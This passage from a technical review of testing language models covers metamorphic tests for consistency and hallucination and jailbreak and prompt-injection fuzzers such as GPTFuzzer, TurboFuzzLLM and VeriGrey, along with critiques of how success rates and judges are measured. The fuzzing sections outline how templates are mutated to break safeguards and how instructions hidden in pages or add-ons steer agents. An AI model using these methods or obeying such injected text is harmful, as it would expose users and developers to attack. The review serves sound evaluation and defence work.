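- answering questions about a passage
- sentiment analysis
- natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
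- relation extraction, or naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

Each task used 1,000 inputs from a standard labelled dataset. The models were GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are more useful for comparing metamorphic relations than for judging current systems.

Altogether they ran about 561,000 test groups, each consisting of a source input and its follow-ups, and the models violated the relation in 18% of them. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. Tasks differed more than models did, from 12% for question answering to 32% for relation extraction. The choice of relation mattered most of all:

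| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chain two inferences (A implies B, B implies C) | A does not contradict C | 0% |
| None | Same | 10% |
| Change capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| Insert words | Same | 17% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Substitute synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Substitute antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
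| Swap the two parties in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Opposite relation | 80% |

The chained inferences almost never failed, partly because the relation is easy to satisfy. The model only has to avoid calling the first and last sentences contradictory, whereas Manino and colleagues required a positive answer.

The row with no change is a control, in which the model received identical text twice. The program judged the model's answers to be different in 10% of these groups. Inserting words, tested on almost the same mix of tasks, led to violations in 17%. The insertions seem to cause extra failures, but a tester who saw only the 17% would attribute far too many failures to them. Other rows are harder to compare with the control because those relations had proportionally more question-answering and inference tests, where violations are rarer.

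### How many of the violations are real?

Three of the researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They had drawn up to three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% is an average over combinations, and the share among all violations could differ. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. Cho and colleagues recommend starting with relations that fail often and produce few false positives, such as inserting words or swapping the parties in a one-way relationship.

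False alarms most often came from transformations that changed the input too much or too little. Hermes 2 wrote the more complex follow-up inputs, including the paraphrases. Using a model avoids much of the broken grammar that simple word substitution produces, but the meaning can still shift. It also adds a model call, for a total of two or three per source input. People can check the rewritten texts, but metamorphic testing was meant to avoid that manual work.

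Comparing free-form answers was the other main problem. LLMorph uses a small language model to turn each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It treats answers as equivalent if the similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds to keep 75% of the real faults in a trial, losing the rest in order to reduce false alarms. Even so, 31% of the false alarms in question answering arose because the program failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was right, as with Charles II, who was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

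Natural language inference did not have this problem, because the model has to choose one of three words. Restricting the output is the easiest remedy, but it rules out summaries, advice and most of what people use chatbots for. When the output is a program or an action, a tester can compare its effects instead of its wording. In one method that Zheng and colleagues describe, the tester asks a model for the same program in several phrasings, runs the resulting programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Another, for agents that carry out tasks such as booking flights, compares the final state of the system. For ordinary prose, a judge model can replace the similarity score, though it also makes mistakes.

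### Disagreement by chance

Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing groups nine more times to check how much randomness had affected their results. Over the ten runs, 62% of the groups failed at least six times and 28% failed every time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems too optimistic, since 38% of the groups failed in half the runs or fewer, and the model had often given inconsistent answers to unchanged inputs. They also did not rerun the groups that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed if rerun.

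Repetition also doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Of the violations confirmed by hand, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms. Among false alarms caused by a bad transformation, the figure was 46%, because a garbled question, such as one about the "apitpul" of Chile, stays garbled on every run. Rerunning tests can therefore show how often a model gives inconsistent answers, but someone still has to check whether the two inputs should have had the same answer.

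The reruns alone came to almost 900,000 further groups, each needing at least two answers from a model. Zheng and colleagues still recommend repeated runs and statistical tests, and they describe a tool for testing agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". A precaution that needs fewer runs is to include a relation with no transformation in every study, as Cho and colleagues did, and compare the other relations' rates with that one's.

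### Models that are consistently wrong

Cho and colleagues took their inputs from labelled collections, so they could also check how many wrong answers the relations had missed. In about 27% of groups, the answer to the source input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the groups that began with a wrong answer.

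Some of those answers may have been correct. In relation extraction, the labels marked 87% of source answers as incorrect, probably because the dataset lists only one relation where several are true. But the results are no better in question answering, where 24% of groups began with a wrong answer and the metamorphic relation still held in seven-eighths of them.

In a further 11% of groups the source answer was correct but the relation failed, which usually means that the model got the follow-up wrong. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that labelled data misses and that can be found without human effort. Some surely are, but the 11% counts all violations, including false alarms that people must spend time removing. They more convincingly suggest running the relations on unlabelled text first, then paying people to label the inputs on which the model was inconsistent.

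This blind spot matters most for hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Several detectors are based on the assumption that a model will be less consistent about things it has made up. Zheng and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, which asks for several answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a warning, and MetaQA, which rewrites an answer into statements with the same or the opposite meaning and checks whether they are logically consistent. Neither method needs a database, but a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every wording, and both methods would fail to flag it.

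### Relations built from known facts

One solution is to check answers against facts from outside the model. Zheng and colleagues' tool MetaRAG does this for systems that look up documents before answering. It splits an answer into individual claims, writes a synonymous and an opposite version of each, and checks both against the retrieved documents. The documents should support the synonymous version and contradict the opposite one. This catches answers that depart from the documents, but not errors in the documents themselves.

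Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, took about 1.6 million facts from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, and derived new ones by logic. Four basic rules do most of the work:

- Negation: if a statement is true, its denial is false.
- Symmetry: if A is different from B, then B is different from A.
- Inversion: if the novelist Haruki Murakami's influences include Richard Brautigan, then Brautigan influenced Murakami.
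- Transitivity: if a temple is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the temple is in Japan.

A fifth rule chains the others. Templates then turn each derived fact into questions. The metamorphic relation is that the model should answer "yes" to a question that agrees with the fact and "no" to one that contradicts it. Because the expected answer comes from the database, this is close to an ordinary test oracle, so Drowzee can catch a model that is consistently wrong.

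Drowzee also checks the model's explanation, because a model can reach the right answer by accident. The small model Llama 2 7B correctly answered yes when asked whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. But its explanation gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960 and placed him in the Chechen wars, although he died in 1945.

To detect this automatically, the program extracts the entities and relations from the explanation and compares them with the known facts. The score for each is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. An answer fails if either score is below 0.8. Applied literally, this rule penalises thorough explanations. One that gives all four expected relations and two other true ones scores 4/6, or 0.67, and fails.

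Drowzee generated 7,200 tests for six models. GPT-4 hallucinated on 24.7% of them, GPT-3.5 on 42.1% and the worst model on 59.8%. The transitivity rule triggered the most hallucinations. Faulty inference accounted for about half of all hallucinations, so many wrong answers came from models that had the relevant facts but combined them badly. Replies such as "I don't know" counted as correct, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer.

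The reliability of these rates depends on the automatic scoring. Li and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of the answers it flags are real hallucinations. They checked 270 cases, found no errors and applied Laplace's rule of succession, which after n successes in a row puts the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2), here 271/272. But they used the same 270 cases to choose the threshold of 0.8, so the estimate is probably higher than a fresh sample would give. Mistakes and gaps in Wikidata also cause mistakes in the tests, and the method covers only questions that a database of simple facts can answer.

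*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version that adds rules about time and can generate some of its reasoning rules automatically. Li and colleagues had found models weak on the order and dates of events, so time was a sensible choice.

### Models that write the tests

Finding good metamorphic relations used to be slow work for specialists, and language models now do part of it. Of the 93 studies that Zheng and colleagues reviewed up to April 2026, 70 used metamorphic testing on language models, 34 used language models to help with metamorphic testing, and some did both. In the second group, models propose relations based on manuals, requirements or source code, write the programs that transform inputs, or rewrite the inputs themselves. Some systems divide the work among several agents and use the results of one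 round to plan the next.

Most of the evidence on relations proposed by language models comes from ordinary software. In an early trial on nine systems, ChatGPT suggested some correct relations, but many others were vague or wrong. A later study of 37 systems found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could produce relations that human testers had overlooked, along with plausible ones that did not hold. The best result Zheng and colleagues report comes from a safety program for thermal-hydraulic design, which is used in engineering cooling systems, for example. With corrections from experts, a model that checked its own proposals found all 44 relations the experts had identified and 24 more.

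Wrong relations are easier to catch in that setting than in language. An engineer can check a proposed rule about water pressure against the physics, but testers have no similar way to settle whether two paraphrases should get the same answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore expect the difficulty to shift from writing relations to validating them. They suggest having experts review proposed relations, having several models criticise them, and trying them on known cases before relying on them.

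They also recommend using different model families to write the tests, answer them and judge the answers, since related models may share the same weaknesses. Cho and colleagues did not always do this. Hermes 2 rewrote many of the inputs it then answered. It had the highest violation rate of the three models, but without a second set of rewrites from another model, nobody can tell whether answering its own rewrites raised or lowered that rate.

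## How do jailbreak fuzzers work, and what do their success rates mean?

Jailbreak fuzzers search for one specific failure, an answer to a request that the model's developer trained it to refuse, whereas metamorphic tests look for inconsistency on any subject. The fuzzers use the loop that AFL runs on ordinary programs. Researchers using them have reported success rates above 90% since 2023, but they have counted successes so differently that the figures are seldom comparable.

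### AFL's loop, rebuilt for prompts

In 2023, people were writing jailbreaks by hand and sharing them online. Many were templates, passages of text with a gap for any harmful question. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of new templates with a tool modelled on AFL. The tool alters the template but not the questions.

| Part of the loop | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
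| Seeds | Sample input files from the tester | 77 templates written by people |
| Selection | Cycles through the queue, guided by coverage | Favours templates with a good record, but also tries neglected ones |
| Mutation | Random changes to bits and bytes | A language model rewrites, merges, lengthens or shortens templates |
| Execution | Runs the program on the altered file | Puts a question into the template and sends it to the model |
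| Oracle | Did the program crash? | Does a classifier label the answer as jailbroken? |
| Keeps an input if | It reaches new code | It succeeds on at least one question |

Random changes to characters would turn most templates into nonsense, so GPTFuzzer has ChatGPT rewrite them instead. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, one template can yield many different rewrites.

Selection has to balance two aims. A template whose variants have worked before deserves more attention, but one that the fuzzer has hardly tried may turn out to be better. Yu and colleagues use a standard formula for this kind of choice:

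$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has selected it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets how much weight to give neglected templates. Suppose c is 0.5 and the fuzzer has run for 100 rounds. A template with an average reward of 0.6 after 40 selections scores 0.84. One with an average of 0.3 after four selections scores 0.98, so the fuzzer picks it next.

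The full version arranges the templates in a family tree and applies a score of this form at each fork. It sometimes stops partway down the tree and gives less weight to successes many generations from the original, to avoid concentrating on one family. On Meta's Llama 2, the best template found this way worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 37% when the fuzzer picked templates at random and 29% when it took them in turn.

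### What success leaves out

AFL uses separate rules to detect failures and to decide which inputs to keep, so it can queue an input that causes no failure, and a crash several mutations later may depend on that input. GPTFuzzer uses one classifier for both purposes and discards every new template that fails to jailbreak the target model.

Yu and colleagues grade answers as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance, or full compliance. In a partial refusal, the model plays the role that the template assigns but withholds the harmful content. A rewrite that moves a model from full to partial refusal may be halfway to a jailbreak, but the fuzzer discards it.

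The loss is greatest on difficult questions. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues fuzzed one question at a time and stopped at the first success. If each question started with a fresh pool, as seems likely, no new template could join it, so every attempt was one step away from a human-written template and the selection rule had no successes to learn from. Even so, with the five best human-written templates as seeds, the fuzzer succeeded on all 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed, after an average of about 22 queries each. This is good evidence that rewording easily defeated Llama 2, but it is little evidence of whether guided search helps.

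Success also doesn't measure novelty. Two templates that work for the same reason get the same credit, whereas AFL would ignore an input that only repeated a known path. Some later searches reward variety, for example across categories of risk. When a fuzzer stops finding successes, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust or the search is stuck. The classifier's mistakes also get into the pool. If the classifier mistakes nonsense for a harmful answer, the template that produced it becomes a seed, and its descendants may fool the classifier in the same way.

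Neuron coverage was not an obvious replacement, given its record on image classifiers, and outsiders could not have computed it for ChatGPT anyway.

### The results of 2023

Yu and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when the fuzzer started from poor seeds. They measured the Llama 2 rate on the smallest chat version, which has 7 billion parameters, using 100 questions from two public datasets. The fuzzer was limited to 50,000 queries and tried each new template on all 100 questions, so it could test about 500 templates. Yu and colleagues then took the five most successful templates and counted a question as a success if any of the five produced a harmful answer. By this count, the success rate was between 87% and 96%, depending on the seeds, and 93% when the seeds were only templates that had failed on every question. The best single template in each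 run worked on 47% to 60% of the questions.

On ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the best human-written template already worked on 99% of the questions, which left little room for improvement. Starting from the three templates that had never worked on ChatGPT, the fuzzer found a template that worked on all 100 questions.

These runs used the same questions to choose the best templates and to score them, which inflates the success rates. Yu and colleagues avoided this in another experiment. They used 80,000 queries to fuzz three models together, then tested the best five templates on 100 new questions and on models not used in the search. At least one of the five templates worked for more than 90% of the questions on Anthropic's Claude 2 and more than 60% on GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old.

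The oracle was a classifier that Yu and colleagues made by training RoBERTa, a small language model, on ChatGPT answers they had labelled by hand. On 1,540 further answers, it recognised 94% of the jailbroken ones and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others. GPT-4 in the same role was slower and wrongly flagged 8.2%. ChatGPT had written all of these answers in response to human-written templates, so the error rates may have been different for other models answering machine-written templates.

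### More successes per query

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, describe a faster successor to GPTFuzzer from Amazon. They found that GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same easy questions, and that it tried each template on every question even when the template wasn't working. Their tool drops a template after it fails on a tenth of the questions in a row. It also adds five kinds of alteration to GPTFuzzer's and learns which kinds suit which family of templates.

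The test of the new tool used 200 questions from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and allowed 4,000 queries in total, or 20 per question. HarmBench's own classifier served as the oracle. The tool jailbroke GPT-4o on 98% of the questions and GPT-4 Turbo on 100%. With the same budget and oracle, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% and 58%, respectively. The new tool's success rate was lower on an older version of GPT-4, at 80%.

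Most of the improvement came from wasting fewer queries. When Goel and colleagues turned off early abandonment of templates, success on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%. This is unsurprising, since 4,000 queries allow only 20 full trials of 200 questions. Removing the new alterations lowered success to 54%, and removing the new selection rules lowered it to 76%. GPTFuzzer reached 69% when they gave it five times as many queries.

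They also made a smaller change, both to their own fuzzer and to GPTFuzzer for the comparison, by dropping each question once a template had gotten the model to answer it. This restores a little of what AFL gets from coverage, because later templates are kept only if they work on a question that no earlier template did.

Later fuzzing work has also targeted other parts of the input. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered the formatting that marks who is speaking in a chat. They reported average success rates of 98.2% on twelve open models and 90% on five commercial ones.

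### Prompt injection and agents

A related attack, prompt injection, uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) adapts the fuzzing loop to this attack. A preparation stage gives every seed and every kind of alteration the same small budget, and a second stage spends the rest on those that did best. Its tasks included making a model produce a particular piece of text and making it reveal a secret message. Both tasks need a simpler oracle than tests for harmful content do, because a program can search the output for the text. Using the resulting prompts, the team placed seventh among more than 4,000 accounts in a public competition within two hours.

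Attackers can also target agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web browsers, indirectly by hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, point out that a fuzzer that learns only whether an attack worked has so little information that it may do no better than random search. Their fuzzer gives a template extra credit for succeeding on a task that no earlier template had broken. Its success rate was 71% against agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini in one benchmark and 70% against agents running on GPT-4o in another, nearly double the rates of the benchmarks' own attacks.

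*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) brought back a true counterpart of AFL's rule of keeping inputs that reach new branches. Branch coverage is no use for an agent, because much the same code runs whatever the model outputs. *VeriGrey* instead recorded the sequence of tools that the agent called and kept any prompt that produced a new sequence, even if the attack failed. For example, if a prompt gets the agent to open a file for the first time, a later variant may get it to send the file somewhere.

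Zhang and colleagues also ran their tool without this feedback to measure its effect, a comparison missing from the experiments on retraining with DeepHunter's images. They allowed 100 runs for each of 97 user tasks and used a hand-written check to decide whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. With GPT-4.1 behind the agent, the full tool achieved 70.7% of these goals, compared with 59.6% without the feedback. On the hardest goals, which usually need several steps, the figures were 43.3% and 21.6%. Stepping stones should matter most on these goals, so the result is good evidence that coverage-style feedback can help. The tool's method of rewriting prompts mattered more, however, as replacing it with a generic one reduced overall success to 44.0%. Their record of a tool call includes its arguments, so two runs that differ only in a file name can count as different behaviour.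 A stricter definition of "new" might work better or worse.

In tests on more recent models, the researchers started with ten malicious add-ons for the personal assistant OpenClaw and searched for variants that would work. They succeeded with all ten when the assistant ran on Kimi K2.5 and with nine when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were vulnerable, but ten cases are too few to rank them.

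### One attack, five success rates

An attack success rate usually counts questions, not attempts. If a fuzzer asks one question 500 times and gets one harmful answer, the question counts as broken. To see how much this matters, consider a hypothetical case in which five teams each test the same model on 100 questions, and every attempt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer.

| What the team does | Success rate it reports |
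|---|---|
| Tries each question once, with an accurate judge | 5% |
| Tries each question 50 times and counts it if any attempt works | 92% |
| Tries 500 templates once on every question and reports the best template | about 13% |
| Tries each question once, but 40 of the questions are harmless and the model always answers them | 43% |
| Tries each question once, with a judge that wrongly passes a fifth of the failures | 24% |

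The second row follows from a formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ is 0.92. The third row is luck, since the best of 500 equally weak templates will look better than it is.

A reader can't correct a published figure just by applying the formula in reverse. For example, each jailbreak attempt might have a 5% chance of success on every question for one model, while for another, attempts always succeed on five of 100 questions and never on the other 95. With one attempt per question, the attack success rate is 5% for both models. With 50 attempts per question, it rises to 92% for the first model and stays at 5% for the second.

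Published comparisons have mixed up these quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a 2023 experiment by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that compared a new method with an established one on Llama 2. The new method scored 89% and the old one 31%, but the new method had 392 answers to choose from for each question and the old one had only one. Even if each attempt at a question has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

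Asking a model the same question repeatedly can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model 160 questions from another study, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers highly random. They got at least one apparently harmful answer to 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study scored 88% on Llama 2, though with a slightly different judge. A fuzzer's success rate therefore means little without the rate for unaltered questions at the same number of attempts.

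Even the 83% is too high as a measure of danger, because the collection includes requests that don't break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading, such as how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of its ten questions on political activities clearly called for a forbidden answer.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They tested both attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One wraps the request in a fictional story, and the other repeatedly rephrases it. When the story attack could produce one answer and the rephrasing attack up to 25, rephrasing had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When each could produce at most five, the story attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The second comparison also used fewer starting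 points for rephrasing, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

### Judges that miscount

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues used this judge on attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It counted 96.0% of the attacks across three small models as successes. The rate was 2.7% with a judge model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 final answers from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English.

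Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had met the same problem with GPT-4. An earlier paper reported a success rate of 43% for translation into Scots Gaelic, but when they repeated the attack, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. They then had five people rate each of 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken) and compared automatic judges with the middle rating. Searching for refusals overstated the average by 0.48. A widely used set of instructions for GPT-4 as a judge overstated it by 0.21. HarmBench's classifier was only 0.01 too high, and so was StrongREJECT, their own judge, which scores an answer as

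$$(1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing thus scores zero even if the model doesn't refuse.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the empty answers: a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but also make it less able to give a useful answer. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests anyway, and on GPT-4o with ordinary multiple-choice questions. In both settings, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse.

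Later audits cast more doubt on the better judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with majority votes by people on 596 answers. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so it would overcount successes by about 17% on that sample. Goel and colleagues used this classifier, so their 98% may be somewhat too high, although the error rate on their fuzzer's output could be quite different.

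Judges can also undercount harmful answers. In the same audit, three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that some small judge models understate jailbreak success more than twentyfold. On one set of answers, every standard judge model with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no compliance, while people and larger models found many cases. A developer relying on such a judge could give an unsafe model a perfect safety score and release it.

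The error can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the rest, so the expected success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

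A judge's false alarms are a particular problem for fuzzers because they make so many attempts. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random. After 50 attempts per question, the reported success rate will be about 40%. Real errors are not random, since a plain refusal is easy to recognise, but the danger is similar. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, concludes that much of the apparent success of an attack that samples up to 10,000 answers per question comes from the judge's false alarms.

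That audit also found that judges were barely better than chance on average, but people labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample was therefore full of difficult cases and lacked the plain refusals that make up most of a fuzzer's output. Some of the apparent judge error is also disagreement about what a jailbreak is, since the labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail, whereas StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer is.

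Breaking the judgement into parts seems to bring it closer to what people decide. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six methods of judging. The judgements from StrongREJECT and another method that splits each request into smaller criteria matched people's most closely, even when the other methods ran on the same underlying model. Nguyen and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a different model from the one it had been checked with, and they warn that the earlier check doesn't carry over.

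### How many faults, and what are they good for?

Jailbreak fuzzers probably find far fewer distinct weaknesses than successful prompts, though nobody has a reliable way to count the weaknesses. When several files crash a program, a programmer can trace each crash to a line of code and merge those with the same cause, but successful jailbreaks can't be traced to lines of code. Goel and colleagues' fuzzer jailbroke GPT-4o on 196 questions with 38 templates. On 100 new questions, the best single template worked on 69% and the best five together worked on 92%, so the other 33 added little. Yu and colleagues admit that GPTFuzzer struggles to find new kinds of attack and that its templates often share expressions or structure, since they all descend from human-written ones.

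Retraining a model can partly test whether different templates exploit the same weakness. If training it to resist some templates also makes it resist others, they probably do. Goel and colleagues came close to trying this. They took 1,171 prompts that had worked on Google's Gemma 7B, paired each with a safe answer and trained the model on the pairs. When they fuzzed it again, the success rate fell from 100% to 26%, but the fuzzer still found 26 working templates, compared with 30 before. The training prompts also contained the same 200 questions as the test, so the model may have learned to refuse those questions more than to resist the templates. Goel and colleagues don't report checking whether it also began to refuse harmless requests.

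The researchers who build these fuzzers defend them mainly on practical grounds, since the output can train safeguards and test whether a repair has worked. Yu and colleagues report that one template worked on an early version of GPT-3.5, failed after an update, and worked again when they added new text at the beginning. The update had apparently blocked the old wording without fixing the weakness. A fixed list of known jailbreaks would have missed that, but fuzzers are designed to produce variants. The PromptFuzz team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist prompt injection, found it more robust, and then broke it again with the same fuzzer.

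Red-teaming does not need an accurate success rate when its purpose is to show that a failure exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that use from their criticism. One harmful answer that a person has read and confirmed is enough, however many attempts it took. Claims of safety need more care. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 refused all 50 unaltered requests when each was asked once. When each was sent 100 times, still without a jailbreak, a manual check found at least one harmful answer to roughly 42% of them.

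## Does neuron coverage say anything useful about a language model?

Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer for agents did better when it kept prompts that led to new sequences of tool calls. Developers who have a model's weights can also track its neurons, which is closer to the original idea. Neuron coverage had been an unreliable guide to faults in image classifiers, but most of those were small networks with a fixed list of answers, so the result might not hold for language models. Several groups have tested neuron coverage on language models since 2022, always using models with open weights.

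### Which numbers to count

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of similar blocks that each have two main parts. An attention layer combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B), and researchers treat each position in the list as a neuron.

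Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, count these outputs. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, also count some numbers computed partway through each layer. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which an attention layer uses to calculate how much each token should draw on the others, because they regard these as steps in a calculation rather than separate units.

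A neuron in an image classifier often has a single output for each picture, but a neuron in a transformer has one for every token. Suppose that a neuron's outputs on a four-token prompt are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and that the threshold is 0.5. Whether the prompt activates the neuron depends on the rule:

| Rule | Value | Activated? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output on any token | 0.9 | Yes |
| Average over the prompt | 0.3 | No |
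| Output on the last token | 0 | No |

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activity over the prompt. This gives one stable number per neuron whatever the prompt's length, but it can hide a short burst of activity like the one above. Zhou and colleagues use the activity at the last token of the prompt. In the models they tested, the activity at each token can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

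In the three larger models, the difference in coverage between jailbreaks and harmless prompts shrank as the model wrote the beginning of its answer. The last prompt token is therefore the best place to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but at that point the model has not written any of the answer that a tester would judge.

The threshold is also awkward to choose, because the typical size of a neuron's output varies so much between models. Zhou and colleagues set it at 0.1 for the smallest model and 50 for the largest. Coverage percentages therefore can't be compared between models.

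### The cost of counting

Several of the measures in *DeepGauge* need the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. For an image classifier, this means running the network on tens of thousands of pictures, or perhaps a million. For Llama 3.1, it would mean running the model on the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta trained it on.

Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 queries, which they put at 0.0002% of the training data. At that rate, all the training data would need about 2.6 million terabytes. A tester could avoid most of this storage by keeping only the lowest and highest output of each neuron, but would still have to run the model on all the training text. Zhou and colleagues rule out the range-based measures because of the time this would take. They rule out surprise coverage for the same reason, although it had done better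 than neuron coverage on some image classifiers.

Ren and colleagues kept the range-based measures but applied them to models fine-tuned on particular tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The training sets for their four classification tasks have between 25,000 and 550,000 examples. Recording ranges on so little text is practical, but the ranges describe the model's behaviour on one task rather than on all the text it was trained on.

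Measures that combine neurons are computationally demanding even without training data. NLC, the layer-based measure built on covariances, needs a number for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 8.4 million for a layer of 4,096. A measure that tracked every group of three would have to cover over 11 billion groups. Zhou and colleagues also dropped causal coverage, an attempt to identify which neurons influence which others, because it took hundreds of times longer than plain neuron coverage. Ren and colleagues included it but applied it to only three layers.

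The simple measures are practical to compute on small models. When Ren and colleagues used three of them together to guide a search for errors, generating 10,000 inputs took about four and a half minutes for classification tasks and over two hours for translation and summarising.

### Thinning out CheckList's tests

*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to use coverage on text models. CheckList can generate hundreds of sentences from one template, many of them nearly the same, such as "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked this aircraft". If two sentences activate the same neurons, the second probably adds little to the test, so Sekhon and colleagues tried to remove it. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that classify text instead of writing it.

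They counted as neurons both the outputs at each word position and the attention weights, which set how much one position draws on another. For inputs of up to 128 tokens, BERT has about 1.3 million of these outputs and 2.4 million attention weights. (The paper gives 0.1 million outputs, apparently because the calculation did not multiply by the 13 layers.) They measured coverage by activation ranges, as in *DeepGauge*.

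The "mask" removes neurons at words that don't matter for the task. To find out which words matter, Sekhon and colleagues froze the model and added a layer that could switch off individual words and the links between pairs of words. They trained this layer to use few links while keeping the model's predictions the same. They then measured coverage using only the words and pairs that remained.

Researchers generated 1,500 examples for each of 23 kinds of sentiment test and discarded any that did not raise coverage. This removed more than 60% of the tests on average. They report that the remaining tests had a higher failure rate than the full set, by 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 points for RoBERTa.

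These gains are much less impressive than they look because they come from the best of ten coverage thresholds, picked separately for each kind of test. On tests that change a name, for example, BERT failed 5.1% of the full set and 100% of the tests left at the best threshold, though presumably very few were left. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the failure rate rose by only 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 points for RoBERTa. Deleting tests at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so selecting them by coverage was only slightly better than random for BERT and slightly worse for RoBERTa. The masks also made little difference. Without them, the failure rate rose by an average of 1.10 points for BERT and fell by an average of 1.10 points for RoBERTa.

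The smaller sets might still have contained a wider variety of failures, but Sekhon and colleagues compared failure rates and did not count distinct faults. They also used coverage to choose extra training examples, which raised BERT's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 90.22% to 90.41%. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised it to 90.45%.

### Jailbreaks and paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues moved to models that generate text and studied a different kind of failure. They tested OPT-125M, Llama 2 7B Chat, Pythia 12B and Gemma 2 27B. OPT and Pythia had no safety training.

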